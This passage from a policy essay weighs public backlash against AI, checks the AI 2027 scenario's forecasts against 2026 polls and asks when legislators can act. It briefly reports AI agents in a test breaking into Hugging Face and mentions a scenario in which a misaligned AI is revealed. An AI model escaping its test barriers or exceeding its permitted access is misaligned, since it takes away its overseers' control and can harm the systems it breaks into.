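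The best counter-argument appears in the article itself. AI threatens lawyers, doctors, writers and accountants. Such professionals make up a larger share of the population than ever before, and they have far more influence over politics and the press than the textile workers had. I would add that a backlash that fails to block a technology may still be followed by rules. The Luddites did not stop the machines, but in 1833 Parliament limited children's hours in textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the limits. American critics of the car lost the fight over the street, but Congress still regulated cars.

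An entry in a 2023 essay contest on AI timelines argued that a backlash could slow AI more than any law. In this account, job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence would make AI research shameful. Researchers would then leave the field, investors would sell, and landlords, banks and other suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies. Laws would follow once the work was stigmatized, as bans on chemical weapons followed the First World War.

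So far, spending on AI has instead risen, sharply so in 2026. Resistance has appeared in the places where companies want to build data centres, which the essay barely considered. Seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their area, and 48 per cent strongly oppose it, according to Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), a Gallup report. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint" on building them. This looks more like the early disputes over reactor sites than like moral stigma. It could produce many local rules on land, water and power, but none would count as a rule on loss of control.

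### The public reaction in *AI 2027*

Few people have written down what they expect the public to do, and when. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does so in a month-by-month scenario about a fictional leading company, OpenBrain. It presents much of the scenario as guesswork, but several details are specific enough to check.

| Date in the scenario | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
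|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | The period has a few weeks left |
| July 2027 | 25 per cent approve of the leading company and 60 per cent disapprove | Not due; 16 per cent expect AI to be good for society and 40 per cent bad |
| October 2027 | A leak reveals a misaligned AI | OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in in July 2026 |
| October 2027 | 20 per cent name AI as the country's most important problem | Not due; about 0.6 per cent named technology in 2025 |
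| October 2027 | Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a joint oversight committee with the company | Not due |

The public mood is about right. Besides the figures in the table, 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), and 73 per cent told Quinnipiac they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Protesters held a "Stop the AI Race" rally in September 2026, though it was in San Francisco (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026).

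The 20 per cent figure is much more doubtful, because it would take a thirtyfold rise in under two years. Americans' priorities changed that fast when covid-19 arrived in 2020, but the pandemic closed schools and workplaces across the country. A survey of 421 forecasters also suggests that people who follow AI closely overestimate how much others think about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast was for 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the top problem by the end of 2025. The figure rose from about 0.4 per cent when they answered to about 0.6, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

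The same forecasters were nearly right about several tests of AI ability. They expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model reached 40.7. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a similar contrast in Kokotajlo's earlier work. His 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like was "eerily accurate" on the technology, but he conceded in conversation with one of them that it had mostly missed the direction of the social effects. Forecasters can extrapolate AI ability from plenty of test scores, but they have only a few polls on public reaction. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since published a survey of forecasts for 2026 that covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion but doesn't list legislation among its subjects.

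In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecasts more boldly that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, while acknowledging that it was a "total nonfactor" in 2024. Gallup's monthly question would show whether the forecast was right, if McGuire accepted it as the measure. Past results make the forecast look unlikely, since technology would have to overtake subjects such as the economy and immigration, which have topped such lists for years.

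In the *AI 2027* scenario, the government responds with a contract and a committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president to stop the company. Events in the months since the break-in have been consistent with this forecast about law.

### When to act

David Collingridge's point about late control, which Orben drew on, is half of a dilemma. The other half is that governments could easily control a technology early in its life but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so.

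The historical cases support the point about late control better than the one about early ignorance. American cities had rebuilt their streets for cars by the time Congress acted, and leaded petrol stayed on sale for some seventy years after doctors objected to it. Both cases show that late control is possible but difficult. People usually named the main hazard within a few years of first use, but they didn't know how likely it was or how bad it would be.

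Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA are a nearly ideal example, since they began strict and NIH relaxed them as evidence came in. European legislators did something similar in 2026 when they postponed parts of the AI Act, though critics could say they were giving in to pressure.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in Washington, the political scientist John Kingdon explained why timing depends on more than evidence. He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that get officials' attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the national mood. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and it often closes quickly. Some windows open unpredictably, for example after a disaster, and others open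 on schedule, when a new president takes office or an old law expires.

The first years of the atomic age were a policy window in Kingdon's sense. Hatz cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed plans that would normally have seemed naive, including one to hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the American version, and the window closed as the Cold War set in. After the Hugging Face break-in, the United States had a visible problem and several proposals but lacked Kingdon's third stream, favorable politics. A forecaster who uses Kingdon's model would therefore watch elections more closely than incidents.

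This is the basis for drafting rules before a crisis. The Exxon Valdez spill supports it, since Congress already had drafts to work from, but after Deepwater Horizon a bill still died in the Senate. The EU's AI Act is better evidence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, so legislators could add duties for general-purpose models to a proposal already in the legislative process. If they had started from nothing in 2023, the European lag would probably have been longer than two years.

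The four main pieces of advice rest on different assumptions, and only one needs a stage model to be true.

| Advice | What has to be true | Does it need a stage model? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until fear subsides | Fear falls by itself, fairly soon, and proves exaggerated | Yes, the tech panic cycle |
| Act early and adjust | Control gets harder as a technology spreads | No |
| Draft rules before a crisis | Chances to legislate arise unpredictably and don't last | No |
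| Build resilience and respond to harms as they appear | Harms arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond | No |

Waiting needs the strongest evidence. Grady and Castro could defend a pause on other grounds, for instance that early rules would protect large companies from competition, and that argument would hold even if their cycle were wrong. The case for drafting in advance doesn't depend on disasters reliably leading to laws. A draft takes little work, so it is worth having even if the chance of using it in any two-year period is only one in five.

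### Whether AI is too fast for the record to apply

All of these estimates use calendar years, and AI may change too quickly for past lags to be a good guide. In *AI 2027*, the emergency in the White House comes three months after the public release of a system better than the typical employee of the leading company. If that is roughly right, lags of three years and seventy years are equally useless for forecasting. Rules can also go out of date while legislators are writing them. Between 2023 and 2026, for example, chatbots gave way to agents.

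Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability is only the first of four steps. Companies then have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to change. Better models do little to speed up this last step. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks.

Legislation moves at human speed. The European Union took more than four years to turn a proposal into the GDPR, and Congress spent eighteen months on a car safety law that hardly anyone voted against. Narayanan and Kapoor's next claim, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it and not when companies develop it, is harder to accept. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, and most of them were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released. Slow adoption by hospitals and insurers gives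 legislators no extra time to deal with an accident in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the test went wrong because the barriers around the agents were weak, and that stronger barriers are the kind of external control they recommend. That would support their policy, but not their view of how much time legislators have.

Fast progress could also make a statute more likely by producing more warning shots, even if Congress acts no faster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each serious incident has a 15 per cent chance of leading to a statute. The chance that at least one of four incidents does so is then 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 per cent. This assumes that earlier incidents don't change the chance for later ones, but people may get used to them, as Americans got used to road deaths. METR had documented dozens of smaller incidents before the summer of 2026, and Congress had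 passed nothing in response.
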